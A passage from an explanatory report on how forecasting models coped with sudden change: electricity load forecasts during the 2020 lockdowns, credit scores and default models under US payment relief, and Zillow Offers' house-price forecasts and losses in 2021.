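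Fine-tuning starts from the old weights and adjusts them in 50 to 100 small steps to fit the lockdown data better. It did about as well as the best Kalman filter. Both methods need some days of new data, so Obst and colleagues also used data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. They measured how the weights of the Italian model had changed and applied the same changes to the French model, scaled to French demand. Over the first two days, the typical error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the frozen model. But Italian demand later recovered faster than French demand, and by the second period the Italian changes made the forecast much worse than no adjustment.

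The blend weighted each method by its recent performance. It did best in both lockdown periods, but its error in the first month was still nearly double the normal level. Real forecasts would probably have been somewhat worse across the table, because the experiment used recorded temperatures and an operator would have only a weather forecast.

Telling the filter when the break occurred was easy in March 2020 because the government announced the lockdown, but most changes have no announced date. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition on Post-covid Day-ahead Electricity Load* (2021) describes a filter that also estimates from the data how fast the multipliers are changing, so nobody has to supply the date. This filter was part of the winning entry in a contest to forecast real load a day ahead over 30 days. The third-place entry, described in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation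 for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021), blended many simpler models and kept revising their weights. These results are good evidence for adaptive methods because the contestants did not know the actual load when they made their forecasts.

Frequent updating can also fail, as Wang and Wang found in New York. They first trained their networks only on pre-lockdown weekends, reasoning that a day at home resembles a weekend. This cut the errors to between 3.9% and 4.1%. They then added each week of lockdown data as it arrived, which did no better overall, with errors between 4.0% and 4.3%. Errors rose sharply in the seventh week, just after they had added the sixth. Wang and Wang blame the new data but do not explain what was wrong with it. The networks trained without any lockdown data also had their worst days around then, so those weeks may have been hard to predict by any method.

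Replacing the weather inputs with figures on people's movements gave errors of 4.8% to 5.3%. Replacing them with counts of COVID-19 cases and deaths gave errors of up to 8.1%, worse than ignoring the pandemic. The networks had no pre-pandemic examples from which to learn how case counts relate to electricity use, and the relationship is only indirect.

### What forecasters' corrections gained and cost

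Grid operators adjusted forecasts by hand before their models adapted. On Monday 16 March, PJM would normally have expected a load of about 100,000 megawatts. Its staff lowered the forecast to 94,500, and the actual load was about 95,500, according to T&D World's *PJM Interconnection Likens COVID-19 Demand Impact to a Snow Day* (2020). The correction reduced the error from 4.7% to 1%. This is a single day from PJM's own account, and the company probably picked a good example, but it shows that people can correct a forecast on the first day of a change, when an adaptive model has no new data to learn from. EDF's experts also had to intervene when the errors of its usual models reached about 5%.

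PJM's staff reran the outdated models with the weather that had actually occurred to estimate what load would have been without the pandemic, according to PJM's *2020 in Review*. The difference between that figure and the actual load was an estimate of the pandemic's effect, which they could use to correct the next forecast. For the same purpose, they fitted simple models to past load and temperature, excluding all 2020 data (S&P Global, 2020).

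Rules of thumb were less reliable. Forecasters compared the lockdown to a weekend, a holiday or a snow day. Obst and colleagues tested one such rule by running their frozen model as if every day were a Saturday. In the first month, the Saturday version had an error of 6.09%, compared with 4.83% for the unadjusted model, because it forecast too little demand. Adding it to the blend of other methods still reduced the blend's error that month from 3.01% to 2.54%, because its low forecasts partly cancelled their high ones. In the second period, adding it raised the blend's error slightly, from 1.44% to 1.49%.

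Manual corrections also lagged as demand kept changing. In mid-April, Smith told Tomich that MISO had been forecasting too much load while demand was falling. The main cost was paying for plants that nobody needed. Neither MISO nor PJM saw any effect on reliability, partly because the change came at a time of year with plenty of spare capacity. PJM's peak on 19 March was under 87,000 megawatts, compared with 151,000 the previous summer. Underforecasting by the same amount during a heatwave could have been far more serious.

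López and colleagues propose automating this kind of intervention. Their method detects when a forecast is out of control and only then corrects it, without changing the underlying model. It reduced errors in the Spanish data during those periods.

### When demand came back

Smith worried in April that if forecasters got used to subtracting a lockdown effect, they might forecast too little demand when shops and factories reopened, perhaps in the middle of summer.

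At PJM the effect did change quickly. Bryson (2020), in *Testimony of Mike Bryson, Senior Vice President*, told US energy regulators that daily peaks had been 8–10% below normal for much of April and 12–14% below in the first half of May. The gap then narrowed considerably, partly because some businesses had reopened but mainly, PJM thought, because people were at home in warmer weather. Heating and cooling make up a larger share of electricity use in homes than in offices and factories, so load had become more sensitive to temperature. This is concept drift, because the same temperature now went with a different load.

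A fixed percentage correction would have failed at that point. Suppose load on a hot day is normally 130, and a forecaster subtracts 12% because that was the gap in May, giving a forecast of 114. If home air conditioning has raised the actual load to 125, the forecast is about 9% too low on a day when a shortage is most dangerous.

Data from 2020 could also contaminate later models. Electricity forecasters usually train on three to five years of history, according to Obst and colleagues, so one lockdown spring makes up between a fifth and a third of a model's April data. If that April was 9% below normal and nothing else in the model corrected for it, the forecast for the next normal April would be 2–3% too low. Instacart's availability model avoided this problem because it used only the last ten days of data, but that also meant it couldn't learn what usually happens at Christmas.

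PJM's staff tried to keep the algorithm for near-term forecasts from learning from pandemic data, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Staff Ponder Pandemic Effect on Load Forecast*. PJM's monthly average errors were between 1.2% and 1.6% in the spring of 2021, so there is no sign that forecasts trained on 2020 caused it serious trouble. Staff may have succeeded in keeping the data out, or recent load and manual corrections may have made up for any bias. The averages do not show the direction of the errors, so they could also hide a small tendency to forecast too low.

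Leaving all of 2020 out of the training data also has a drawback. *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* notes that some lockdown habits, such as working from home and getting up later, were likely to last for months or years. A model trained without that year will not predict a repeat of April's lockdown demand, but it will also lack the first data on how people's mornings had changed.

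## Credit scores and default models under payment relief, 2020 to 2026

A lender may wait two years to find out whether a borrower was a good risk, whereas a grid operator learns within a day how far off a forecast was. In 2020 American lenders also lost part of the information they use to judge borrowers, because Congress let people postpone payments on many loans and required lenders to report most of those accounts as up to date. Average credit scores then rose while unemployment reached its highest level since the Great Depression. The scores still ranked borrowers fairly well, but a given score came to mean a higher risk of default than before.

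### From payment history to a chance of default

A credit score sums up a person's borrowing record in one number. Most of the research below uses the Equifax score, which predicts whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next 24 months (Kowalik, Liu and Wang, 2021, *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*). Its formula is secret, but the main inputs to credit scores are payment history, loan balances and utilisation, the share of a card's limit that the borrower is using (Goodman, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020*).

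A credit score only ranks borrowers by risk. To turn it into a chance of default, a lender looks up how often past borrowers with that score defaulted. Suppose 10% of those who scored 620 defaulted, so the odds of repayment were 9:1, and every 40 points above that doubled the odds. A score of 660 then means odds of 18:1, or a 5.3% chance of default, and a score of 700 means a 2.7% chance. A lender willing to accept a risk of up to 5.3% sets its cutoff at 660. The cutoff works only if people with higher scores are safer and 660 still corresponds to 5.3%.

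### Mortgage models before 2008

That correspondence had already broken down once, in the American mortgage market. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that lenders caused the breakdown. A lender that keeps a mortgage has reason to find out things that no form records, such as whether the applicant's job is at risk or whether the appraiser inflated the value of the house. An investor who buys the mortgage can't verify such facts, and so pays only for the recorded ones. Between 1997 and 2006, the share of new subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit) that lenders packaged and sold to investors rose from about 30% to almost 85%, which left lenders with less reason to look for unrecorded facts.

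In a hypothetical pool of 100 loan applicants with identical forms, 80 have a 5% chance of default and the other 20, whose jobs are insecure, have a 40% chance. A careful loan officer turns away the 20, and about 5% of the loans default. If the officer stops asking about jobs, all 100 applicants get loans and about 12 default. A model trained on the earlier loans still predicts 5%, because nothing on the forms has changed. This concept drift comes from a change in how the model's users screen applicants.

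Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2000. Its inputs included the credit score, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, the interest rate and whether the borrower had documented their income. They then used the model, without refitting it, to predict which loans from 2001 to 2006 would default within two years. It underpredicted defaults in every year, by a growing margin. It predicted that about 6% of the 2004 loans would default, but 13.9% did. The errors were largest for people with low scores and small deposits, for whom the unrecorded facts matter most. In a similar test entirely within the earlier period, on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, the average error was about zero.

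Falling house prices are an alternative explanation that matters a great deal for loans made after 2004. They can't account for the earlier loans, because national prices were not below their level of two years earlier until August 2007.

| Average underprediction, in percentage points | 2005 loans | 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Model refitted to all earlier years | 8.3 | 15.1 |
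| Refitted, and given the next two years' house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Rajan and colleagues conclude that about half of the error remains once the model includes future house prices. That is half of the refitted model's error; of the frozen model's error, a third remains for 2005 and a quarter for 2006. But even the refitted model had an unrealistic advantage, because it was fitted to two-year outcomes of loans issued up to the year before, and a real lender would not yet have had those outcomes.

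Evidence for the proposed cause is less direct. In 1997 the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders had stopped using much other information. But the data did not include how many loans each lender sold, so anything else that grew steadily over those years would fit the trend about as well. In the journal version, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) say more bluntly that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the facts they reported to investors, even if other facts pointed to a worse borrower.

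Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that loan sales fully explain the failures. Using mortgages from across the market issued between 2004 and 2016, they found that default models could be very inaccurate on later loans even after 2008, when the private market for packaged mortgages had all but disappeared. They found that machine-learning models failed too. They think the relation between what a lender knows when making a loan and what later happens to the borrower is inherently unstable. Training on a mix of good and bad years generally made logistic regression steadier but did little for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Their results don't rule out Rajan and colleagues' explanation for the early 2000s, but they show that a default model can also fail when it doesn't apply.

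### Missed payments that left no mark

In March 2020 the CARES Act, the main US pandemic relief law, gave homeowners with federally backed mortgages the right to pause payments for up to a year and automatically paused payments on federally held student loans. Other lenders offered relief voluntarily. If a borrower kept to a relief agreement, the law required the lender to "report the credit obligation or account as current" (quoted in BCLP's *U.S. COVID-19*, 2020).

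For example, suppose a default model scores 1,000 borrowers: 900 with clean records, of whom 2% default, and 100 with missed payments, of whom 20% default. Suppose relief then keeps the missed payments of 60 people in the second group off their records, so that 960 people appear to have clean records. The relief also covers everything those 60 owe, so none of them can default until it ends.

| | Before relief | During relief | After relief |
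|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers with clean records | 900 | 960 | 960 |
| Defaults among them | 18 | 18 | 30 |
| Actual default rate | 2% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Model's prediction | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The model looks as accurate as ever while relief lasts. After relief ends, 30 of the 960 borrowers in the "clean" group default, or 3.1%, but the model still predicts 2%. The 60 borrowers account for 12 of those defaults, and nothing in their records distinguishes them from the other 900. Penn's cancer clinics had much the same problem when a model treated a skipped blood test as a sign of good health.

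Hiding missed payments also makes the ranking of borrowers by risk less accurate, which the label shift at the invented hospital did not do. The AUROC falls from 0.72 to 0.59. If a lender rejects everyone with a missed payment on record, hiding some of those payments reduces the number of future defaulters it turns away from 20 of 38 to eight.

The law was narrower than this. If a borrower had fallen behind before the relief began, lenders were supposed to keep reporting the account as delinquent until the borrower caught up, according to Hunton's *CARES Act Imposes New Rules for Credit Reporting Under FCRA*. Lenders seem to have been less strict in practice. About 8% of borrowers were already behind on their mortgages when they entered relief, and lenders then reported the vast majority of them as current, according to Surane's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid*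 (Insurance Journal, 2021). That would help explain why the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found, as the same article reports, that scores rose by an average of 14 points among homeowners who took mortgage relief and by only seven among those who did not. On the invented scale, a 14-point rise would lower a borrower's apparent chance of default from 5.3% to 4.2%.

People could have known about this problem without waiting for losses. In May 2021, a New York Fed analyst told reporters that credit scores "may be less informative" because of the relief programmes.

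### Why scores rose in a recession

Kowalik and colleagues found that the average household credit score, which had been flat at about 712 until March 2020, was seven points higher by September. Low scores rose most, with the 5th percentile gaining 16 points, the median 5.5, and the 95th percentile almost none. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, scores took three years to rise as much. Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024) found in *The Effects of Credit Score Migration* that the share of people with subprime scores (below 620) fell from about 23% to 18% over the pandemic as a whole.

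Economists within the Federal Reserve system disagreed about why credit scores had risen. Goodman and colleagues concluded in April 2021 that payment relief had largely caused the rise. Scores had risen most among people with the lowest scores, and in that group, recorded delinquencies had fallen most on mortgages and student loans, where the law required relief.

Kowalik and colleagues attributed the rise in scores to lower credit card balances. People had less to spend on during lockdowns, and many probably used government payments to pay down their cards. A ten-point fall in utilisation was associated with a nine-point rise in the score. Relief clearly protected the households that used it. Missing three months of mortgage payments lowered a household's score by 11 to 14 points in 2019, but by only about one point in 2020. However, fewer than 2% of all households were in mortgage relief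 and not paying, so even if each of them had lost 13 points, the national average would have been only about a quarter of a point lower.

The arithmetic is correct but applies only to mortgages. Kowalik and colleagues left out student loans, where the pause was automatic, and *Debt Moratoria*, a study of that pause, found that it raised borrowers' scores. Changes in card use also explained less than half of the rise in scores in the spring of 2020. Both causes probably contributed, but they have different implications for a lender, because a borrower who has paid down a card owes less, at least for now, whereas a missed payment that never reached the file leaves the lender without that information.

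### The same ranking at a different level

The best evidence on whether scores still worked comes from credit cards. *Credit card delinquencies are higher than in 2019*, a 2024 analysis by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, tracked cards by the year people opened them. Of the cards opened in 2016, 8% had become seriously delinquent after about four years. Cards from 2021 reached 8% just after two years, and those from 2022 even sooner.

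The analysts attributed this mostly to a change in who was getting new cards, rather than to a broken model. The average score of all consumers had risen by ten points, while the average score of people getting new cards had fallen. Between 2014 and 2019, the typical new cardholder ranked near the middle of the population, but by 2021 the average rank had dropped to the 42nd percentile. When the analysts reweighted the recent cards to match the mix of ranks in 2016 to 2019, almost all of the difference disappeared. Somebody at the 30th percentile in 2021 was about as risky as somebody at that percentile a few years earlier.

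The scores still ranked borrowers by risk, but the default rate at a given score changed. On the invented scale, if every score rises by ten points and nobody's long-term risk changes, a cutoff of 660 admits people who would once have scored 650. Their chance of default is 6.2%, compared with 5.3% for people who scored 660 before the rise. The AUROC is unaffected because the order of borrowers stays the same, and lenders can correct for the shift by raising the cutoff ten points or setting it by percentile.

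For loans outstanding in the third quarter of 2023, Driscoll and colleagues compared delinquency by borrowers' recent credit scores with delinquency by their scores at the end of 2019.

| Share of balances delinquent | Car loans, recent scores | Car loans, 2019 scores | Cards, recent scores | Cards, 2019 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime (below 620) | 15.2% | 10.4% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Near prime (620–719) | 2.6% | 2.5% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
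| Prime (above 719) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

News reports treated the 15.2% rate for subprime car loans as a sign of severe hardship because it was the highest since 2000. Driscoll and colleagues attribute much of it to safer borrowers leaving the subprime group as their scores rose. The recent scores also separate good borrowers from bad more sharply than the old ones do, which is mild evidence that relief didn't scramble the ranking. But the recent scores had the advantage of being newer, so the comparison can't show that they were as good as a one-year-old score would have been in normal times.

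There is some evidence that credit scores became less reliable for people whose scores had risen. *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency* looks at people whose scores had been below 600 three years earlier and above 600 one year earlier. Before the pandemic, their card delinquencies followed much the same pattern as everyone else's. For those whose scores rose during the pandemic, the gap between their delinquencies and everyone else's widened and stayed wide. This is compatible with the CFPB's result, because a minority of borrowers with inflated scores can do badly without much changing the average for their rank. But the essay compares people whose scores rose with all cardholders, and a comparison with people who had the same score but had not just improved would be more informative.

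Prosperity Now's *From Scores to Signals* reports that the two main American credit scores, FICO and VantageScore, both ranked mortgage borrowers reliably from 2013 to 2023. VantageScore hosts the report on its website, and the data cover only loans at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose borrowers had already passed a credit check.

Not all of the later losses had to do with credit scores. By early 2023, delinquencies on cards and car loans had returned to or exceeded their pre-pandemic levels. In *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates*, Adams, Barnes and colleagues (2025) point to renewed growth in card debt as government support faded, looser lending, and higher car prices and interest rates, which raised monthly car payments by nearly 30% between 2020 and 2023. Even a perfectly calibrated score from 2020 could not have accounted for car payments that borrowers took on later.

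It is unclear how many lenders knew that a given score had come to indicate more risk. In 2020 banks told the Federal Reserve that they were tightening their standards, while the average rank of new cardholders was falling, so some had probably not noticed the change. The CFPB leaves open whether lenders took more risk in 2021 and 2022 by miscalculation or by choice. A Citizens Financial Group executive said that the pandemic had "artificially inflated" scores but that lenders were prepared, according to Fox Business' *Loan delinquencies could be early sign of economic trouble*. By the end of 2024 the average score of people opening new cards was above its pre-pandemic level, as *Are Recently Issued Credit Card Accounts More Risky?* found, so lenders did eventually adjust.

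### Were the scores right while relief lasted?

The scores were arguably never wrong. Relief and government payments made default less likely, and a borrower can't miss a payment that the law has suspended. Among cards opened before 2020, delinquencies hardly grew in 2020 and early 2021, as higher scores would have implied.

The argument is strongest for student loans, because the Equifax score predicts only the next 24 months and the relief lasted much longer. Payments stopped in March 2020 and became due again in the autumn of 2023. Missed payments did not count against borrowers' scores for another year, according to the Star-Telegram, a Texas newspaper. They began to reappear in credit files in early 2025. Ignoring federal student loans was therefore correct for any score calculated before early 2023, because the whole prediction window closed before a missed payment on those loans could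 show up.

The score was accurate, but it did not predict what many lenders needed to know. A lender approving a five-year car loan in 2021 needed to know how the borrower would cope after the relief ended, and no 24-month score was built to predict that. Relief on one debt also did not always make borrowers more likely to repay their other debts. A study described in Fortune (2023) found that student borrowers already in financial distress took on more debt during the payment pause, and that their delinquencies on credit cards and car loans were rising before student loan payments resumed.

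### Corrections by hand, and a survey of British banks

A lender that knows which of its accounts are in relief can correct the forecast by hand, which bankers call an overlay. In the example of 1,000 borrowers, the model predicts about 27 defaults once relief ends. A manager who knows that 60 of the clean records are misleading can add 60 × (20% − 2%), or about 11, to get the true figure of 38.

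In practice, lenders know about payment relief only on their own loans. A credit report sometimes notes that another lender has granted relief, but Kowalik and colleagues point out that these notes are optional. They identified non-payers by looking for mortgages that lenders had marked as current but whose balance had not fallen for three months. A lender with the same data could have done the same.

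Some loss models needed a correction in the opposite direction. Banks have to set money aside for future losses, which they often forecast from economic conditions such as unemployment. Given the American unemployment rate of 14.8% in April 2020, a model fitted to earlier recessions would predict a wave of defaults, but delinquencies fell. Staff who lowered the forecast had to judge how many defaults the relief had prevented and how many it had only postponed, with very little help from past data.

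In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks, 17 British and nine foreign, which together accounted for about 88% of UK bank assets. Nine banks, around 35%, said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, think the likely cause was large changes in unemployment and mortgage relief, which also meant banks had to recalibrate their traditional models.

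The figure is weak evidence that the pandemic broke banks' models, though it is often cited as proof. Banks assessed their own models, and the survey did not measure how much any model had worsened. It also covered every use of machine learning, including fraud detection and customer enquiries, where outcomes are known far sooner than for loans. Five months into the pandemic, no bank could have known the two-year default rate of loans it had made since March. The banks that reported no harm may have had sound models, or may not have had the outcomes to tell. In response to the survey, the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) called for more continuous monitoring in place of one-off tests.

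Even so, half of the banks said machine learning had become more important to their future operations, and none said it had become less important. One new use was predicting which Bounce Back Loans were unlikely to be repaid. The government had guaranteed 100% of these relief loans to small businesses and told lenders to skip the credit check.

### Student loans return to the record

The student-loan pause hid new missed payments. From 2022 a second programme, "Fresh Start", also removed old ones by letting borrowers who had defaulted before the pandemic return to good standing. The median score of borrowers with defaulted loans rose from 564 to 608 in a year, according to the Star-Telegram. On the invented scale, that would cut the apparent chance of default from 23% to 12%. *How the Student Loan Payment Pause Affected Borrowers’ Credit Access*, a Boston Fed study, reports that erasing the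 old missed payments raised scores "almost mechanically" and gave borrowers more access to other credit.

In March 2025, the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, estimated in *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* that the scores of more than nine million borrowers would drop significantly once missed payments reappeared on credit reports. The recorded delinquency rate on student loans then jumped from below 1% to nearly 8% in a single quarter, according to *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (Haughwout, Lee and colleagues, 2025). CBS News reported that scores fell by more than 100 points for 2.2 million borrowers, and by at least 150 for a million.

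Many of these people had probably stopped paying long before. Someone who made no payments after the autumn of 2023 could keep a clean record for over a year and use it to apply for a car loan. On the invented scale, a fall from 700 to 600 raises the apparent chance of default from 2.7% to 13.6%. For that borrower, the fall would have happened without any change in behaviour, because the score was only then reflecting payments missed earlier.

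Later figures are hard to compare. The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, says delinquent borrowers' credit scores fell by an average of 57 points over the first three quarters of 2025, while The College Investor cites New York Fed data showing a fall of 91 points for 3.6 million people newly in default, who had been behind for longer. The Century Foundation also says that nearly a quarter of borrowers with a payment due are delinquent, almost three times the rate in 2019. In May 2026 the New York Fed's *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* put the share of student debt that was past due at just over 10%, close to its pre-pandemic level. The Century Foundation's rate is a share of borrowers with a payment due, while the New York Fed's is a share of dollars owed, which may explain most of the gap.

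The new, lower scores may not be accurate either. A model trained on files from 2020 to 2024 had almost no missed student-loan payments to learn from, and one trained on older files learned from a different group of people. Three quarters of the borrowers now moving from delinquency into default had never defaulted on a student loan before, according to the Century Foundation. Still, early evidence suggests that missed student-loan payments are informative about a borrower's other debts. Liberty Street Economics finds that borrowers in default on student loans are more likely to be behind on their other loans, though it calls fears of wider contagion premature.

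## House-price forecasts at Zillow Offers, 2021

A company that buys and resells houses learns within months whether its forecasts were right, sooner than a lender does. Zillow, which runs the most visited property website in the United States, discovered in autumn 2021 that it had overpaid for thousands of houses. In November it closed Zillow Offers, its business of buying and reselling them. According to later reporting, managers had been raising offers well above what the company's models and analysts advised, although people usually attribute the overpayment to a failed algorithm.

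### A forecast and a 2% margin

Zillow has published estimates of house values, called Zestimates, since 2006. In 2018 it also began making cash offers for houses, which it repaired lightly and resold. This business is known as iBuying, and Opendoor had started it four years earlier. The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed against Zillow on behalf of its shareholders, describes how the company set a price. Staff adjusted the Zestimate, and other models estimated how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in that time. After an inspection, Zillow deducted repair costs and made a final offer.

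Zillow meant to earn money from fees and services such as mortgages, so it aimed to come within 2% of breaking even on resales, before interest. Zillow (2021) told investors on a November conference call that this target had required accurate price forecasts three to six months ahead.

Suppose a house is worth $380,000 today and local prices are rising by 1.3% a month. The model extrapolates that growth and forecasts a resale price of $400,000 in four months. Repairs, upkeep and selling will cost $28,000, so the company pays $368,000 for the house and expects a profit of $4,000, or 1%. Then growth slows to 0.5% a month and the house sells for $388,000. Prices kept rising and the forecast was only 3% too high, but the company lost $8,000, or about 2%. If the forecast had been 6% too high, the company would have lost about $20,000.

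Errors about single houses are less dangerous than errors about the whole market. Bloomberg Businessweek puts the Zestimate's median error at 2% for houses already on the market and 6.9% for others. Most of the houses Zillow bought were not yet on the market, according to a company statement in Fortune (2022). Inspections and staff checks presumably reduced those errors, and the random ones would largely cancel out across thousands of houses. An error about price growth does not cancel out because it affects every house in a city in the same direction.

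### From too few houses to too many

The models' first mistake in 2021 was to expect too little growth. Annual growth in US house values had risen from under 4% in February 2020 to over 13% in May 2021, as Tucker (2021) told Congress. Zillow's houses therefore resold for more than it had planned, with a return before interest of 5.5% in the first quarter and 5.8% in the second. Its offers were also too low to attract many sellers, and it fell behind its target for purchases. Executives saw that the company "was making too much money", in the words of an article reposted as CREtech's *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*

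Zillow responded by buying much faster.

| 2021 | Houses bought | Houses sold | Unsold at end of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 1,856 | 1,965 | 1,422 |
| April to June | 3,805 | 2,086 | 3,142 |
| July to September | 9,680 | 3,032 | about 9,800 |
| October to December | 8,594 | 8,353 | about 10,000 |

In the second half of the year, house prices went on rising, but more slowly. Allen Parker, the finance chief, explained on the November call that Zillow had chosen to speed up its buying while its forecasts were lagging behind the boom, and that price growth had then dropped sharply. (Forecasters everywhere were struggling with pandemic data. "COVID broke our models", a housing economist said in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*.)

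On 18 October, Zillow stopped signing contracts for the rest of the year, blaming a backlog of renovations. Analysts at the investment bank KeyBanc then found that two thirds of the Zillow listings they examined were priced below what the company had paid, by an average of 4.5%. On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on houses it had agreed to buy but did not yet own.

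In its next letter to shareholders, Zillow (2022) reported that it had lost an average of $24,738 on each house sold in the last quarter, or 6.2% of the sale price, before interest. Over the year, the division lost $881 million before tax. Zillow paid $350,000 for one of the houses Fortune traced, listed it almost immediately for $366,000, and sold it three months later for $329,000.

### Sellers accept the offers that are too high

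Because of adverse selection, a buyer that relies on a model will tend to overpay even if the model is right on average. Owners know things about their houses that are missing from the model's data, and many have talked to a local agent. As Mind Matters (2021) explains, an owner may well accept an offer that is too high, but will probably turn down a low one and sell through an agent.

Suppose a company makes offers on 300 houses. A third of the offers are 5% too high, a third are right and a third are 5% too low, so the average error is zero.

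| Offer | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 5% too high | 20 | 80 |
| Right | 8 | 92 |
| 5% too low | 2 | 98 |

The company in this example buys 30 houses, a tenth of those it bid for, and overpays by an average of 3%, which is already outside a margin of 2%. Barton gave a matching acceptance rate on the November call, saying that only about 10% of serious sellers had taken Zillow's offer.

Zillow seems to have tested its offers in a way that could not reveal this problem. In February 2021 its chief analytics officer, Stan Humphries, said on television that owners who had refused an offer later sold for within 1% of it, so the company was "very accurate". The chief operating officer described the same comparison in March. But in the example, the 270 refused offers are only 0.3% too low on average, because the high and low ones nearly cancel out. A company that checked only those offers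 would conclude that its pricing was excellent, even while overpaying by an average of 3% on the houses it bought.

Adverse selection can't explain the losses of late 2021 by itself, because it must also have affected the houses that Zillow resold at a healthy profit that spring, when rising prices more than made up for it. It may have worsened as the market cooled, since an owner who sees neighbours' houses sitting unsold has more reason to take a generous offer.

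A rising acceptance rate can be a sign that a company is overpaying for houses, long before it resells them. Inman (2021) quoted an employee in southern California who said that Zillow was buying 74% of the houses whose owners asked for an offer, when executives wanted 50% to 60%. That figure is hard to reconcile with Barton's 10%, unless the employee was counting only owners late in the process or only one region.

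### What managers added to the offers

In the spring of 2021 Zillow began an effort, which employees called "Project Ketchup", to catch up with Opendoor. The shareholders' complaint draws on articles in the *Wall Street Journal*, Bloomberg and Business Insider and on interviews with former employees. According to the *Journal*, the company programmed its system to add to the prices its analysts had suggested, and one of these additions, the "gross pricing overlay", could reach 7%. A former employee who worked on forecasts said the increase averaged 7% to 8% across all markets between May and July.

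A pricing analyst said that the additions he saw started at about $10,000 and reached $100,000, and that by September they applied to 90% of offers. When he reviewed houses that had failed to sell, he always concluded that they would have sold at his original price. Managers also deducted less for repairs and paid contractors less, which made offers more attractive but led some contractors to refuse the work.

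In the example of 300 houses, suppose the company raises every offer by 5%. A third of the offers are now 10% too high, a third are 5% too high and a third are right. If 35 owners accept the offers that are 10% too high, and owners respond to the other offers as before, the company buys 63 houses instead of 30. Its average overpayment rises from 3% to 7%. If each house is worth $400,000, the total overpayment rises about fivefold, from $360,000 to $1.8 million.

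No court has tested these accounts. In October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the suit, subject to a judge's approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). It is also unclear whether managers were simply overruling the software. The pricing analyst believed, though he could not say why, that the additions were the machine-learning team's own forecast of prices 60 to 90 days ahead. When his colleagues complained that the amounts were too high, that team insisted they were correct. Zillow's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), its appeal to the Supreme Court, refers to "manual adjustments" meant to make the pricing algorithms more accurate.

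That description is plausible. Zillow aimed to break even but had been making 5.5% to 5.8% on each house, so its offers were too low that spring. Adding 7% to 8% was somewhat too much, and would have turned that profit into a loss of about 2% even if prices had kept rising as fast. In June the company also introduced a new version of the Zestimate that it said would react faster to the market. If the new version had caught up with the boom, the additions may have counted some of the price growth twice.

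The bigger mistake was leaving the correction in place. The analyst said the additions continued until November, months after growth had slowed. Grid forecasters ran the same risk with their lockdown corrections in 2020.

### How much of the loss came from the model?

Between the second quarter and the fourth, the average return before interest fell from a gain of 5.8% to a loss of 6.2%, or 12 percentage points. If the former employee's estimate is right, the additions account for seven or eight of those points. This calculation is rough because it relies on one person's memory and because Zillow would not have bought many of these houses at lower prices.

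The remaining four or five points can't all be forecasting error either. Bloomberg Businessweek found that the median time Zillow held a house before selling it grew from about 50 days in March to 84 in October. An employee told Business Insider that each house cost about $225 a day to hold. At that rate, 34 extra days would cost $7,650, or nearly 2% of a $400,000 house, although part of that is interest, which the returns above leave out. Zillow was also selling in a hurry by the end. Slower price growth than the models predicted probably explains much of the rest.

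Barton said that prices had proved impossible to forecast well enough. He noted that the errors had gone in both directions, and said that at the size the business needed to reach, a similar error might endanger the whole company. The wind-down partly supports his explanation. Write-downs came to about $400 million, some $160 million less than Zillow had forecast in November, because houses resold for more than it expected. Its forecasts were well off within a few months, this time too low, even though the buying spree had ended. But Barton also told analysts that Zillow could solve its forecasting problems in most markets, and that it could not solve the problem of how much capital it would have to risk.

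Zillow's competitors did better in the same market in 2021. Redfin, another property website that bought houses, began making more cautious offers in March. Its staff reviewed the similar houses used to price every offer, according to The Real Deal's *Humans vs machines* (2021), whereas Zillow had cut back its human checks to make offers faster. In October, Opendoor was still selling houses in Phoenix for more than it had paid, though its margin there had shrunk. In Atlanta it was listing houses at 6.5% above its purchase price, compared with 1.3% for Zillow. An unforeseeable change in the housing market should have hurt all these companies, so most of the difference probably came from Zillow's own decisions.

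Zillow's rivals had a worse year in 2022, when mortgage rates more than doubled and house sales slumped. Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion, and Redfin closed its house-buying business that November despite its more careful checks. Barton was right that the business was exposed to sudden changes in prices, but the change that hurt the whole industry came after Zillow had left.

Zillow Offers is only partly an example of models failing to keep up with change. Its models fell behind the market in early 2021, but that error made its offers too low, so it bought too few houses and made more money on them than it intended. The large losses came after it raised its offers to correct the error, bought five times as many houses in a quarter, and kept the correction after the boom had slowed. Even if the machine-learning team calculated the increases, managers chose to keep buying at those prices while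 their own analysts were telling them the prices were too high.

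## Who noticed, and how they found out

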